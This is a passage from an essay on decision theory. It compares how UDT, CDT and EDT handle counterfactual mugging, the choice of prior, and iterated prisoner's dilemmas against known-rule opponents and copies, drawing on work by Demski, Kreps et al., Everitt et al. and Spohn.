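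For the single-toss series, the argument averages over many series instead of over rounds. If an agent expects a hundred such series of ten rounds, each settled by its own coin, being a payer will cost it $1,000 in each of about fifty series and bring it $100,000 in each of about fifty others, for a net gain of around $4,950,000. An agent that could choose its own dispositions at the outset would make itself a payer in all hundred, including those where it loses money, because Omega rewards only agents that would have paid on tails. A designer who wanted the agent to prosper would make the same choice.

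This is a good explanation of why there might be agents that pay, but it requires the hundred tosses to be independent. If one coin decides all hundred series, the agent faces Demski's problem again, with larger sums. The kind of shaping also matters, because a learner that adjusts to its own results would only ever see payments cost it money.

It is less clear that the explanation gives an agent a reason to pay. Yudkowsky wrote that he had no general theory under which the agent should pay once it knows how the coin landed. A commenter on Nesov's post argued that if you want to be the sort of person who does X given Y, you had better do X when Y happens. The reply was that the coin has already landed, so the two outcomes are no longer equally probable.

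UDT's recommendation doesn't depend on any of this history. Under UDT, an agent should keep paying forever in the single-toss series, even if it has met no other Omega and never will. An agent that accepts this advice treats expected value under the prior as the right standard even when its own gains and losses will never average out. That standard may be reasonable, and the dynamic inconsistency of the alternatives counts in its favour, but the profits from repeated play can't justify it.

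### When to take the prior

If the standard is expected value by the prior, the choice of prior determines whether the agent should pay in the single-toss series. Let h be the prior probability of heads. Paying is better when h × $10,000 exceeds (1 − h) × $100, or when h is above 1/101 (just under 1%). An agent that takes its prior from before the toss has h = 0.5 and pays every week, while one that takes it from after the toss has h = 0 and never pays.

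When each round uses a new coin, the choice of prior matters much less. The agent could update its prior every round on everything before the latest toss, and it would still pay each time.

In Nesov's story, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it never knew the deal without knowing the result. This complicates picking the moment just before the toss, which looks like the natural choice. Demski's other variant replaces the coin with a binary digit of π, so there is no toss, only a time before the agent has worked out the digit. One commenter would pay every week in the coin version but leaned towards never paying in the π version, because a world in which π had a different digit would be inconsistent. Another wondered whether the agent should stop paying on the day it would have calculated the digit anyway.

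An agent could reason from even earlier beliefs, those it held before it had heard of Omega. It may then have given the whole deal a probability of one in a billion. This low probability alone doesn't change the decision, because it scales down the gain and the loss equally. But an agent reasoning from those beliefs must also consider other unlikely possibilities. A commenter under Nesov's post invented No-mega, an equally honest predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet one or the other for a single round, and No-mega with probability p, paying is better only when (1 − p) × $4,950 exceeds p × $10,000, so p must be below about 33%. An agent that updates would rule out No-mega on meeting Omega, but a UDT agent must keep counting No-mega at its original probability.

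Demski illustrates this worry with a planet of lizards who richly reward any agent whose policy is to update. Suppose the prior gives the agent a 1% chance of being there and a 99% chance of facing Omega's ten-round, single-toss series on Earth. If the lizards' reward is worth more than about $4.9 million, an agent following UDT will refuse to pay Omega on Earth, no matter how long it has lived there or how clear it is that there are no lizards. Demski thinks an agent needs a broad prior to learn about the world, and that a broad prior will contain many such odd possibilities.

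One reader replied that lizards who reward updating should be offset by others who punish it. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but he doubted that everything would cancel. Another reader pointed out that an agent that updates can also start out assigning a high probability to some strange god and obey it for life. Demski answered that such an agent can at least lower that probability as evidence comes in, whereas for UDT only the starting probability counts.

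He sketches a compromise in which the agent's prior lags behind its evidence. Let Pₜ be the beliefs the agent would have if it had updated on everything up to time t. At time t, the agent follows UDT with the older beliefs P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. Suppose the agent sees the coin in week one and f(t) is t/10, rounded down. It pays for the first nine weeks and refuses from the tenth, when the toss enters its prior. If a new coin is tossed each week, the agent keeps paying, because its prior never includes the latest toss. The lizards also eventually drop out of the prior.

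Judged by the agent's original prior, the compromise has an expected value of nine payments' worth, or $44,550, over fifty years of the single-toss series, compared with $12,870,000 for paying throughout. An agent that began with an even prior would want to prevent its later self from making the change, so the inconsistency that UDT was supposed to remove returns. Demski responds that nobody has proved that UDT agents would leave themselves unmodified either, and that a reason isn't automatically good because it comes from the prior. He also does not go as far as endorsing the lagging prior as a requirement of rationality. His response is strong when the prior is broad and full of lizards, because an agent has grounds to distrust such a prior. It is much weaker in the single-toss series, where the prior only has to be right that the coin was fair.

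## The iterated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with a known rule

Omega gains nothing from its game with the agent, whereas a partner in the iterated prisoner's dilemma earns points too. But if the agent already knows the partner's rule, it can look for the best reply without using the partner's interests to predict what the partner will do.

The payoffs are the same as before: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a defector whose partner cooperates and gets 0. The agent wants the highest total. Schwarz, in *Iterated prisoner dilemmas*, points out that this goal is a stipulation. If the payoffs in each round measured everything a player cared about, defecting would by definition be right in every round, even in a repeated game. The payoffs here are therefore points, which players add up over the rounds like money.

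### Working back from a known last round

David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by helping each other harvest, but a farmer who has already had help has no selfish reason to return it the next day. The other farmer foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the story to introduce backward induction.

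The same reasoning applies to ten rounds. In round ten, there are no later rounds to affect, so both players defect. In round nine, neither player's choice can change what happens in round ten, so both defect again, and so on back to round one. Each player gets 10 points, when they could have had 30 if both had always cooperated.

A long-standing objection to backward induction is that it requires players to consider histories that it rules out. To choose its move in round ten, a player has to consider what it would do after nine rounds of mutual cooperation, which can never happen if both players are sure to reason backward. A player who reached that point would have learned that one of its assumptions was false, and it isn't obvious that it should still expect its partner to defect.

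Another version of the argument avoids this. Suppose two policies are best replies to each other and lead to some cooperation. In the last round where anyone cooperates, a player who does so could instead defect, and keep defecting to the end. That player would gain at least 1 point immediately and lose nothing later, because they were only getting 1 a round from then on and can't get less than 1 by defecting. So the policies weren't best replies to each other. However, this version assumes that each player correctly anticipates the other's policy, and doesn't account for how they came to do so.

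Real players often cooperate anyway. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two people play a slightly lopsided prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. As Skyrms recounts in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life* (2022), both cooperated in 60 of the rounds and both defected in only 14. Flood concluded that John Nash's equilibrium was unlikely to be a realistic solution. Nash replied that the experiment was one large game, in which a strategy must include reactions to the other player's moves. He accepted that constant defection was the exact equilibrium, but thought a hundred rounds were too many for anyone to reason back through.

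Nash also suggested a pair of strategies in which each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever, which game theorists now call grim trigger. He described this pair as very nearly an equilibrium in the hundred-round game. With the payoffs used here, a player facing grim trigger gets 300 by always cooperating and 302 by defecting only in the last round, a difference of 0.02 points a round. He added that the pair can be an exact equilibrium if the players don't know when the game will end.

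### When no round is known to be the last

Suppose another round follows each one with probability δ, and the opponent plays grim trigger. Cooperating throughout earns an expected 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now earns 5, followed by 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14.

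Tit for tat is more forgiving, which makes it easier to exploit. After defecting once, the agent can restore cooperation by cooperating in the next round while its opponent retaliates. Over those two rounds, the agent gets 5 + 0 × δ, compared with 3 + 3δ for cooperating in both. Cooperation is at least as good when 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. Since tit for tat always cooperates with itself, it also becomes a best reply to itself at this threshold.

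The best reply to tit for tat therefore depends on δ. Below 1/4, the agent should always defect. Between 1/4 and 2/3, it should alternate, defecting in one round and cooperating in the next. Above 2/3, it should always cooperate. At δ = 0.6, for example, alternating earns about 7.8, always cooperating earns 7.5 and always defecting earns 6.5.

Under tit for tat, a player can also do worse by punishing a defection than by forgiving it. Suppose that δ = 0.9, both players use tit for tat, and one of them defects by accident. If the other retaliates as the rule requires, the two take turns defecting, and the retaliator can expect about 26.3 points from then on. Forgiving the accident would bring 30. Grim trigger doesn't have this problem. Its threat is credible because, once the punishment starts, each player expects the other to defect and can do no better than defect too.

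Mutual cooperation is one of many possible results. By the folk theorem, if δ is high enough, any feasible average payoffs can be sustained in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than it can guarantee itself. In this game a player can guarantee itself 1 a round by always defecting. Suppose two players cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds the first defects and the second cooperates, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection. In the long run the first player averages 4 a round and the second 1.5. This is an equilibrium at δ = 0.9, because the second player would get even less by deviating.

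The folk theorem got its name because game theorists knew the result before anyone published it. According to Skyrms, James Friedman published a version in 1971 in which players punish by returning to an equilibrium of the single game. In 1986, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a stronger version, in which the other players can hold a deviating player down to the minimum payoff it can secure. Swistak (2025) explains in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that people speak of folk theorems in the plural because the same abundance of equilibria appears in different versions of the game. None of the theorems picks out one equilibrium, so players still need a way to settle on the same one. An agent that already knows its opponent's rule doesn't have this problem.

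### A little doubt in a long game

Backward induction also requires the players to be certain about each other. In *[SEQ RERUN] The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong discussion of a 2008 post by Yudkowsky, one commenter argued that defecting in the first of a hundred rounds makes little sense unless the player is extremely confident that the opponent won't reciprocate cooperation.

The argument is strong if the opponent might be playing grim trigger. Suppose there are ten rounds and the opponent plays grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. An agent that cooperates first and then adapts scores 32 against grim trigger and 9 against constant defection. An agent that defects first scores 14 and 10. Cooperating first is therefore better when q is above 1/19, or about 5%. But the commenter's example used a form of tit for tat, which makes the argument much weaker.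 An agent that defects first against tit for tat can see that its opponent opened with cooperation, restore cooperation and still score 31, so cooperating first is better only if the probability of tit for tat is above one half.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) analyses what happens when the other player is also reasoning about this doubt. The two players, Row and Column, each want to maximise their own total score and know the number of rounds, but Column thinks there is a small probability q that Row can only play tit for tat.

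If Row ever departs from tit for tat, Column learns that Row is an ordinary selfish player, and both defect for the rest of the game by backward induction. A selfish Row therefore has reason to protect its reputation as a possible tit-for-tat player. Column can try cooperating until Row defects. Column loses little this way if Row is selfish and gains a lot if Row really is a tit-for-tat player, so with many rounds left Column can expect a high payoff. Row can get nearly as much as Column by imitating tit for tat, and with enough rounds left this is worth more than a single profitable defection.

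With the payoffs used here, their proof implies that a selfish Row is certain to play tit for tat as long as more than 6/q + 2 rounds remain, or more than 602 rounds if q is 1%. The number of rounds in which either player defects also has a limit, which depends on q but not on the length of the game, so nearly all the rounds in a million-round game would be cooperative.

The result is less informative about short games. In a ten-round game, q must be above 75% for the formula to guarantee that Row will imitate tit for tat at the start. Cooperation may well begin with much less doubt, since Kreps and colleagues say their bounds are not tight. They also show that cooperation can arise even when Column has no real doubt about Row. It can be enough that Row isn't sure what Column knows, because Row may then try to fool Column, and Column may gain by pretending to be fooled.

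The kind of doubt also matters. If the players suspect only that their opponent might enjoy mutual cooperation, both must have this suspicion for cooperation to last, and even then it doesn't last in some equilibria. Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and reported that it appeared to predict behaviour well. Their subjects cooperated more when they were more likely to be facing a tit-for-tat robot.

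Other small changes can restore cooperation in finite games. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough. Skyrms describes a result by Abraham Neyman about players with limited memory, modelled as simple machines. A small machine can play tit for tat, but it can't count to the last round of a long game, so it can't wait until that round to defect.

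### Ten rounds against tit for tat

Now let the agent know for certain that its opponent plays tit for tat for exactly ten rounds. The opponent's moves depend only on the agent's past moves, and the agent's current choice is no evidence about the opponent's current choice. The main plans earn:

| Agent's plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Cooperate nine times, then defect | 32 |
| Cooperate ten times | 30 |
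| Cooperate eight times, then defect twice | 30 |
| Defect ten times | 14 |

CDT, EDT and UDT agents all cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last. A CDT agent in round nine compares 3 + 5 = 8 for cooperating now and defecting next with 5 + 1 = 6 for defecting in both rounds. In any earlier round, defecting gains 2 points but loses 3 in the next round, when the agent has to cooperate against a retaliating opponent to restore mutual cooperation. EDT and UDT agents agree for the same reasons as they did with the record-based predictor in Newcomb's problem.

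This fits AlephNeil's point that an agent with a perfect memory can update at every move if nobody reads its policy. To see why, let h be any history at which the agent may have to act. The expected total of a policy π is then the sum of two parts:

E[U | π] = (expected total from courses of play that never reach h) + P(h | π) × E[U | h, π]

Here P(h | π) is the probability of reaching h. The act that π prescribes at h does not affect the first part, which covers games that do not reach h, or P(h | π), because the game reaches h before the agent acts there. It affects only E[U | h, π], which is what an agent that updates on h tries to maximise. So if the agent works back from the last round and picks the best act at every history, the resulting policy is also best by the prior. The argument holds even if the opponent has its own preferences or chooses at random, as long as it responds only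 to moves that the agent has made. It fails if the opponent can read the agent's policy, because the first part then depends on what the agent would do at h.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz shows that when a predictor is involved, a CDT agent choosing step by step can act differently than it would if it chose a whole plan at the start. This can happen even if the agent's basic desires stay the same, it updates by conditioning, and it knows that it will choose rationally at each step.

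His example is Arif Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance. The agent first takes one box or two. The closed box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box, and the other box is empty. The agent then bets on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. If the agent chose both acts together, CDT would reject every plan that bets on a correct prediction, because making the opposite choice at both steps always pays $50 more. Taking one box and betting on a correct prediction pays $125 or −$75, depending on the prediction, while taking two and betting against it pays $175 or −$25. Yet at the second step, an agent that trusts the predictor bets that the prediction was right. Schwarz replies that an agent controls only its present choice, so comparing whole plans can misrepresent its situation.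 This conflict doesn't arise against tit for tat, where the best plan is also the one the agent will carry out.

The plans can still differ in situations the agent never expects to reach. Suppose the agent defects by accident in round four. An agent choosing step by step cooperates in round five to restore mutual cooperation and finishes with a total of 31. A UDT agent that thought an accident impossible had no reason, when it made its plan, to prefer this response to any other. If its prior had given accidents even a small probability, it would have planned the same response.

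A fixed rule can also be hostile. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion worked out how a player who could publicly commit to a rule might exploit a selfish opponent over a hundred rounds. In a ten-round version with the payoffs used here, the opponent defects for seven rounds. It then plays tit for tat for the last three if the agent has cooperated every time, and otherwise defects in all three. The agent does best by cooperating until the last round and then defecting, which earns it 0 in each of the first seven rounds, then 3, 3 and 5. It gets 11 points and its opponent 41, whereas defecting throughout would give it 10. All three theories recommend this policy, provided that the rule is fixed. If the opponent chose the rule because it foresaw that the agent would give in, the agent's policy helped determine the rule, and the formula no longer applies.

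### An opponent that foresees the last move

Suppose the opponent can read the agent's policy before round one. It plays tit for tat if it foresees that the agent would cooperate with tit for tat in all ten rounds, and otherwise it always defects. The agent knows this rule.

A UDT agent cooperates in all ten rounds and earns 30 points. If its policy were to defect in round ten, the opponent would defect in every round, and the agent would earn at most 10. If it still cooperated in the first nine rounds, it would earn only 1. Defecting in the last round gains 2 points against ordinary tit for tat, but loses at least 20 against this opponent.

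A CDT agent gets 10 points. If it reached round ten with cooperation intact, the opponent would cooperate whatever the agent did, so the agent would defect to get 5 instead of 3. The opponent foresees this and defects from the start, and the agent also foresees it and defects too. An EDT agent also gets 10, for the same reason that it took both transparent boxes: the opponent's first move has already revealed its decision.

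Cooperating to the end can be the better plan even if the opponent judges the agent only slightly better than chance. If the opponent judges correctly with probability p, a UDT agent that plans to cooperate to the end, but to stop if the opponent defects, has an expected payoff of 30p + 9(1 − p). The same plan with a defection in the last round has an expected payoff of 9p + 32(1 − p). Cooperating to the end is better when p is above 23/44, or about 52%.

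The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions why players whose intentions are visible to each other should be expected to carry out an intention once it pays to ignore it. It suggests that such players may do better by forming irrevocable "action protocols". A CDT agent would want to adopt one here before the opponent reads the agent, just as it would want to bind itself before Newcomb's predictor studied it. A UDT agent doesn't need one, since it keeps to its original policy anyway.

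Comparing whole policies can take a great deal of computation if an agent evaluates each one separately. Before round k, the opponent may have made any of 2ᵏ⁻¹ sequences of moves, so ten rounds contain 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible situations. A deterministic policy chooses between two moves in each, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. This count includes only policies that depend on the opponent's moves alone, because an agent that follows its policy can work out its own past moves from them. The number would be far larger if policies also specified how to respond to the agent's own mistakes in following them.

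Working backward against ordinary tit for tat takes only 19 comparisons, one for the first round and two for each later round, because the opponent may be about to cooperate or defect. A UDT agent can use this shortcut against any record-based opponent because it leads to the same policy. It can't rely on the shortcut against a policy-reader. The policy-reader described here is easy to handle because it checks only one thing, but another might respond to any of the 1,023 prescriptions.

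### People facing a known robot

*Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) tested how well people do against a known rule. Subjects played 24 indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a computer that used grim trigger. They first had to pass a quiz on the rule, and the screen showed the computer's next move before each choice. Subjects earned 75 points for mutual cooperation, 30 for mutual defection, 120 for defecting against a cooperator and 15 for cooperating against a defector. These payoffs give the same threshold as those above, so a subject who wanted the most points on average should have cooperated throughout when δ was above 1/2 and defected throughout when it was below.

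One group of students and one group of workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, played online at six values of δ from 0.1 to 0.7. After referees questioned how robust the results were, a third group, also students, played in a laboratory at values from 0.1 to 0.85, and so had longer games.

| | Students online (100) | Online workers (149) | Students in the laboratory (101) |
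|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in round one at δ = 0.1 | 9.5% | 25.5% | 15.4% |
| Cooperated in round one at the highest δ | 76% | 74% | 78% |
| Made the best choice every time | 2 people | 1 person | 3 people |
| Cooperated after defecting, at least once | 52% | 54% | 60% |

People responded to the chance of another round, but much less sharply than the theory requires. At δ = 0.4, where defecting was right, more than half of each online group cooperated in the first round, as did nearly half of the laboratory group. Risk aversion doesn't explain this, since it should have made people defect more.

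Cooperating after a defection was the clearest mistake. Grim trigger never cooperates again once the player has defected, so this move could only lower the player's payoff from 30 points to 15. Duffy and colleagues chose grim trigger over tit for tat partly because the same move may be a sensible way to restore cooperation against tit for tat. Some players may have slipped or been checking that the computer followed its rule. But about a quarter of the online students and three in ten of the online workers made the mistake in at least three games, which is harder to explain that way.

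Many subjects also cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently trying to guess the last round. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing", and it became more common with experience in the online groups. It would have been right if subjects had known the number of rounds. But with a fixed δ, the game is no more likely to end in round five than in round one, so if cooperating was right at the start, it is still right later. A few online subjects got lucky and earned more than the best policy would have. Nobody in the laboratory group did, and about 86% of that group could have earned more by cooperating in every round of every game.

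The mistakes aren't evidence for CDT, EDT or UDT over the others, because all three recommend the same choices against this robot. But they do make games between people harder to interpret. Many subjects defected even though they could see the robot's next move on the screen and so had no reason to distrust it. When someone defects against another person after several rounds of cooperation, they may therefore not have stopped trusting their partner, although that is a natural explanation.

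## The repeated prisoner's dilemma between copies and near-copies

The computer in Duffy and colleagues' experiment followed the same rule against every player. An agent playing against its copy has no separate rule to learn, so it can predict the copy's move only by working out its own move.

### Ten rounds against an exact copy

Suppose two exact copies play ten rounds and both know it. In round one they face the same situation, so they make the same move. Each then remembers either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so they face the same situation again in round two. The same reasoning applies to every later round, so neither ever exploits the other.

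A UDT agent's policy determines both players' moves, so it cooperates in all ten rounds and gets 30. An EDT agent gets the same total by deciding one round at a time. In round ten, cooperating is evidence that the copy is cooperating too, so the agent expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. It will cooperate in round ten whatever happens in round nine, so the same comparison applies to round nine and every earlier round. Backward induction still applies, but it starts from a last round in which both players cooperate.

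CDT agents defect throughout, by backward induction, and get 10 each. The argument requires common knowledge of rationality, meaning that both players are rational, both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Spohn, in *A Rationalization of Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, accepts that under this assumption constant defection is the only rational policy according to the standard theory, and calls the lack of a fully rational case for cooperation a scandal.

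Copies that know they are copies nearly have this common knowledge automatically, since each knows how it reasons. This is a disadvantage for CDT agents, because the doubt about the other player that sustains cooperation in Kreps and colleagues' model is missing when a CDT agent faces an exact copy, unless the agent is also unsure about itself.

The horizon matters only to the CDT agents. If the game continues with probability δ after each round, EDT and UDT copies cooperate throughout at any δ, while CDT copies need a δ of at least 1/2 to cooperate and may defect even then. These results apply to agents that know they face a copy and reason from that knowledge. Agents that learn how to play may behave differently. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports a shift toward CDT in one language model.

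EDT and UDT can recommend different actions after an accident. Suppose one copy defects by mistake in round four while the other cooperates. The two now have different memories, so the same decision procedure may lead them to act differently. A UDT agent chose its policy before knowing whether it would make the mistake or suffer from it, so it maximizes the average of the two players' payoffs. That average is 3 per round if both cooperate, 2.5 if one exploits the other and 1 if both defect, so both keep cooperating after the mistake. An EDT agent already knows which player it is. With one round left, it cooperates only if its choice is still strong enough evidence of what the other will do.

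### How alike the players have to be

The LessWrong page *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* describes twins who sit in separate rooms and know that they reason in the same way, using the same considerations. Most players who resemble each other are less alike than that. Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same move as the agent, whichever move that is. For an EDT agent playing one round, the two moves are worth:

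Cooperate: 3p

Defect: p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3p ≥ 5 − 4p, or p ≥ 5/7 (about 71%). For the twins, a match probability just above 50% is enough, because they play for the same sums as Lewis's prisoners.

The probability of a match can differ between the two moves. If the other player cooperates with probability a when the agent does, and with probability b when the agent defects, EDT recommends cooperating when 3a ≥ 1 + 4b. The recommendation therefore depends on the values of a and b as well as the gap between them. With a = 0.4 and b = 0, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting is worth 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.6, the gap is the same, but cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 3.4. For a given gap, cooperation is harder to justify among players who mostly cooperate, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against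 a defector.

If p stays the same in every round, regardless of what happened earlier, the number of rounds doesn't affect which choice is better. At p = 0.8, an EDT agent expects 24 points from cooperating ten times and 18 from defecting ten times. But players learn from watching each other over several rounds, which can change p.

### When past play removes the correlation

Suppose a game lasts two rounds and half of all pairs of players are cooperative, meaning that each player cooperates with probability 0.9 in every round. In the other half, the uncooperative pairs, each player cooperates with probability 0.1. Given the kind of pair, all moves are independent. The players know everything except which kind of pair they are in.

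If an EDT agent cooperates in round one, there is a 90% chance that it is in a cooperative pair. The other player then cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 3 × 0.82 = 2.46. If the agent defects, the other player cooperates with probability 0.18, so defecting has an expected payoff of 5 × 0.18 + 0.82 = 1.72. The agent therefore cooperates. The case for cooperating is stronger when round two is included, because cooperating in round one is also evidence that the other player will cooperate in round two.

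What the agent does in round two depends on what it has seen:

| Result of round one | Probability of a cooperative pair | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 98.8% | 2.70 | 4.28 |
| One cooperated | 50% | 2.46 | 1.72 |
| Both defected | 1.2% | 0.54 | 1.40 |

After mutual cooperation, the agent defects. It is already almost certain that the pair is cooperative, so its second move adds little evidence. The other player cooperates with probability 0.90 if the agent does and 0.82 if it doesn't. The agent cooperates after a round in which one player defected and the other cooperated, because only that result leaves it as unsure about the pair as it was at the start. In the last round, EDT recommends cooperating only when the probability of a cooperative pair is between about 9% and 85%.

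Once the kind of pair is known, the agent's move gives no further information about the other player's move. In statistical terms, the kind of pair screens off one move from the other. Past play gradually reveals which kind of pair it is. In a cooperative pair, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 4.6. In an uncooperative pair, cooperating is worth 0.3 and defecting 1.4. Defecting is better in both, and cooperators do better on average only because most of them are in cooperative pairs. A CDT agent takes the kind of pair as given and defects twice.

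If the EDT agent had to fix both moves in advance, it would choose to cooperate twice. As an unconditional plan, this is worth 5.34, because two cooperative moves are strong evidence of a cooperative pair. Cooperating and then defecting is worth 4.5, and defecting twice is worth 2.88. The agent would therefore like to commit to cooperating twice, but when it chooses round by round, it abandons that plan as soon as the first round goes well. Counterfactual mugging involves the same sort of dynamic inconsistency, though here there is no predictor.

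A UDT agent that conditions on its policy the way EDT conditions on an act cooperates twice. That is the best of the eight available policies, including those that react to the other player's first move. On AlephNeil's reading of UDT, however, the agent should ignore the correlation and defect twice, because the kind of pair doesn't depend on what the agent's procedure returns, just as the smoking lesion didn't.

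### When past play strengthens it

The moves of exact copies stay correlated however many rounds they play. After nine rounds of mutual cooperation, each copy knows what its decision procedure returned in the nine earlier situations, but not what it returns in the tenth. Only that tenth output would screen off one copy's move from the other's, and neither copy has it until it has decided.

Cooperating can be the better choice even when the agent is unsure whether its opponent is a copy. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its opponent is an exact copy, and a 50% chance that the opponent tosses a fair coin in each round. Their moves then match with probability 3/4, just above the 5/7 threshold for cooperation, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.25 and defecting has one of 2. If the first moves match, the probability that the opponent is a copy rises to 2/3, and the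 probability of another match rises to 5/6. The expected payoffs are then 2.5 for cooperating and about 1.67 for defecting. After nine matching rounds, the agent is 99.8% sure that it is facing a copy.

A single mismatch would prove that the opponent was not a copy. The agent would then defect for the rest of the game, since defecting against a coin-tosser earns an average of 3 points a round and cooperating earns 1.5. EDT and UDT both recommend this policy. It looks like grim trigger, but the agent doesn't defect to punish the opponent.

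Mutual cooperation therefore has opposite effects in the two examples. If the players resemble each other because of a fixed tendency, their past moves reveal that tendency, and a player's next move adds no evidence about the other's. If they may instead share a decision procedure, matching past moves make this more likely, and each player's next move is still evidence about the other's.

### Conditioning on an act or on a whole policy

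*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives a general framework for examples like the cooperative and uncooperative pairs. An agent alternates between acting and observing for a fixed number of steps. A hidden state, such as whether the pair is cooperative, may influence both what the agent does and what it observes. The agent's model of the world must also give each of its own possible acts a nonzero probability, because an evidential agent can't condition on an act it is certain not to perform.

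Let h be the history so far, a the next act, π the agent's policy from now on and e the next observation. Everitt and colleagues define three theories, which differ in the probability they use for e:

Act-level evidential: P(e | h, a)

Policy-level evidential: P(e | h, π)

Causal: P(e | h, do(a))

All three update on h and require a policy that the agent will still prefer at every later history. The causal theory has no separate policy-level version, because intervening on future acts gives no evidence about the present.

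The two evidential theories lead to different choices in a medical example. Half of all agents carry a parasite that causes an illness, and agents who fall ill lose 10 points. A doctor can remove the parasite beforehand for 4 points. Agents who stay away from the doctor may meet a kitten, and petting it earns 1 point. Infected agents pet kittens 80% of the time, and healthy ones 20%. The act-level agent values staying away at about −4.3, so it sees the doctor. The policy-level agent also knows that it would not pet a kitten and counts this as evidence that it is healthy, so it values staying away at about −3.5 and doesn't see the doctor. The causal agent sees the doctor and would pet a kitten.

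In the two-round game, the plan to cooperate twice has the highest value at the start, but the policy-level agent does not carry it out. In round two, only one act of the policy remains. After mutual cooperation, an agent following either evidential theory therefore compares 2.70 for cooperating with 4.28 for defecting, and defects. The policy-level agent foresees this in round one and still cooperates there, but its expected total falls from 5.34 to 4.87.

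The same thing happens in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look inside the closed box before choosing. With a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box has a policy-level value of $990,000 whether the agent looks first or not. An evidential agent would take both boxes if it looked, so it avoids looking. Everitt and colleagues judge theories by how much their followers win, and they count being indifferent to looking and then taking one box as the winning behaviour. None of their three theories recommends it. A UDT agent that conditions on its policy behaves this way because it doesn't update after looking. To reach UDT's answer, an agent must therefore both choose by policy and keep using the prior.

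In another of their examples, the causal agent pays $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes, if it can sign before the predictor makes the prediction. It ends up with $700,000, whereas the evidential agents don't buy the contract and expect $990,000. A CDT agent facing its copy would not give up points for a similar contract if it had to sign in private. Its signature would not cause the copy to sign or to cooperate, so it would expect only to lose points.

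In this framework, the causal theory's advice can depend on how someone describes the problem. If a modeller replaces the hidden state with chance correlations that have the same overall probabilities, the causal agent chooses like the act-level evidential one. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding which description is right. They also acknowledge that their causal models leave out the logical link between two players running the same source code. They conclude that neither CDT nor EDT, as they formalise them, is the final answer.

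### Whether an agent already knows its type

The EDT agent cooperates in the first round of the two-round game because its move gives it evidence about itself. But an agent usually knows a good deal about its motives before it acts. If players in cooperative pairs feel more inclined to cooperate, the agent can notice the inclination and infer what kind of pair it is in. Its move then adds no evidence, and EDT recommends defecting from the start. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, because it is usually used to defend EDT against the charge that it recommends giving up smoking in the lesion case. Spohn cites Ellery Eells's 1982 version of EDT, which recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Similarly, in Everitt and colleagues' framework, the act-level evidential theory and the causal theory always agree when there is only one possible hidden state.

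The argument works only if the agent knows itself well enough. If an EDT agent's hunch about what kind of pair it belongs to were right 91% of the time, the agent would defect in a single round whatever the hunch was. If the hunch were right 80% of the time, the agent would still cooperate. Some of what makes two players act alike, such as how they weigh competing arguments, may not show up as an inclination, and the agent may discover it only by reaching a conclusion.

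The objection is much weaker against exact copies. An agent could know all its motives, and even have access to its own source code, without knowing what the code returns in the present situation, and if it did know, it would have nothing left to decide.

Spohn raises a more basic objection in *Strategic Rationality*. He argues that an agent can predict its later behaviour but should not assign probabilities to the act it is now choosing, because such a probability can only result from deliberation. EDT can partly avoid this objection, since it needs only the probabilities conditional on each act. But Spohn also holds that if the other player's present move is causally independent of the agent's, the agent must treat it as probabilistically independent too. On that view, a rational agent could not base its choice on the round-one probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18.

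### Spohn's attempts at a causal explanation

This position makes it hard for Spohn to explain cooperation, which he thinks must be rationally possible even when the players know which round is last. He doesn't want to rely on players' doubts about each other's rationality, as reputation models do, because ideally rational players should be able to do at least as well as ordinary ones.

His first solution allows the players to expect correlations between their later moves, but not their present ones. An agent's beliefs and utilities at a given time cause its act at that time, so two players' later moves can be correlated only if their later beliefs or utilities are. Correlated beliefs alone are not enough. In round two, a player could have reason to cooperate only if it believed that the moves in round three were correlated. That would require a belief about round four, and so on until the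 last round, when there are no later moves to have beliefs about.

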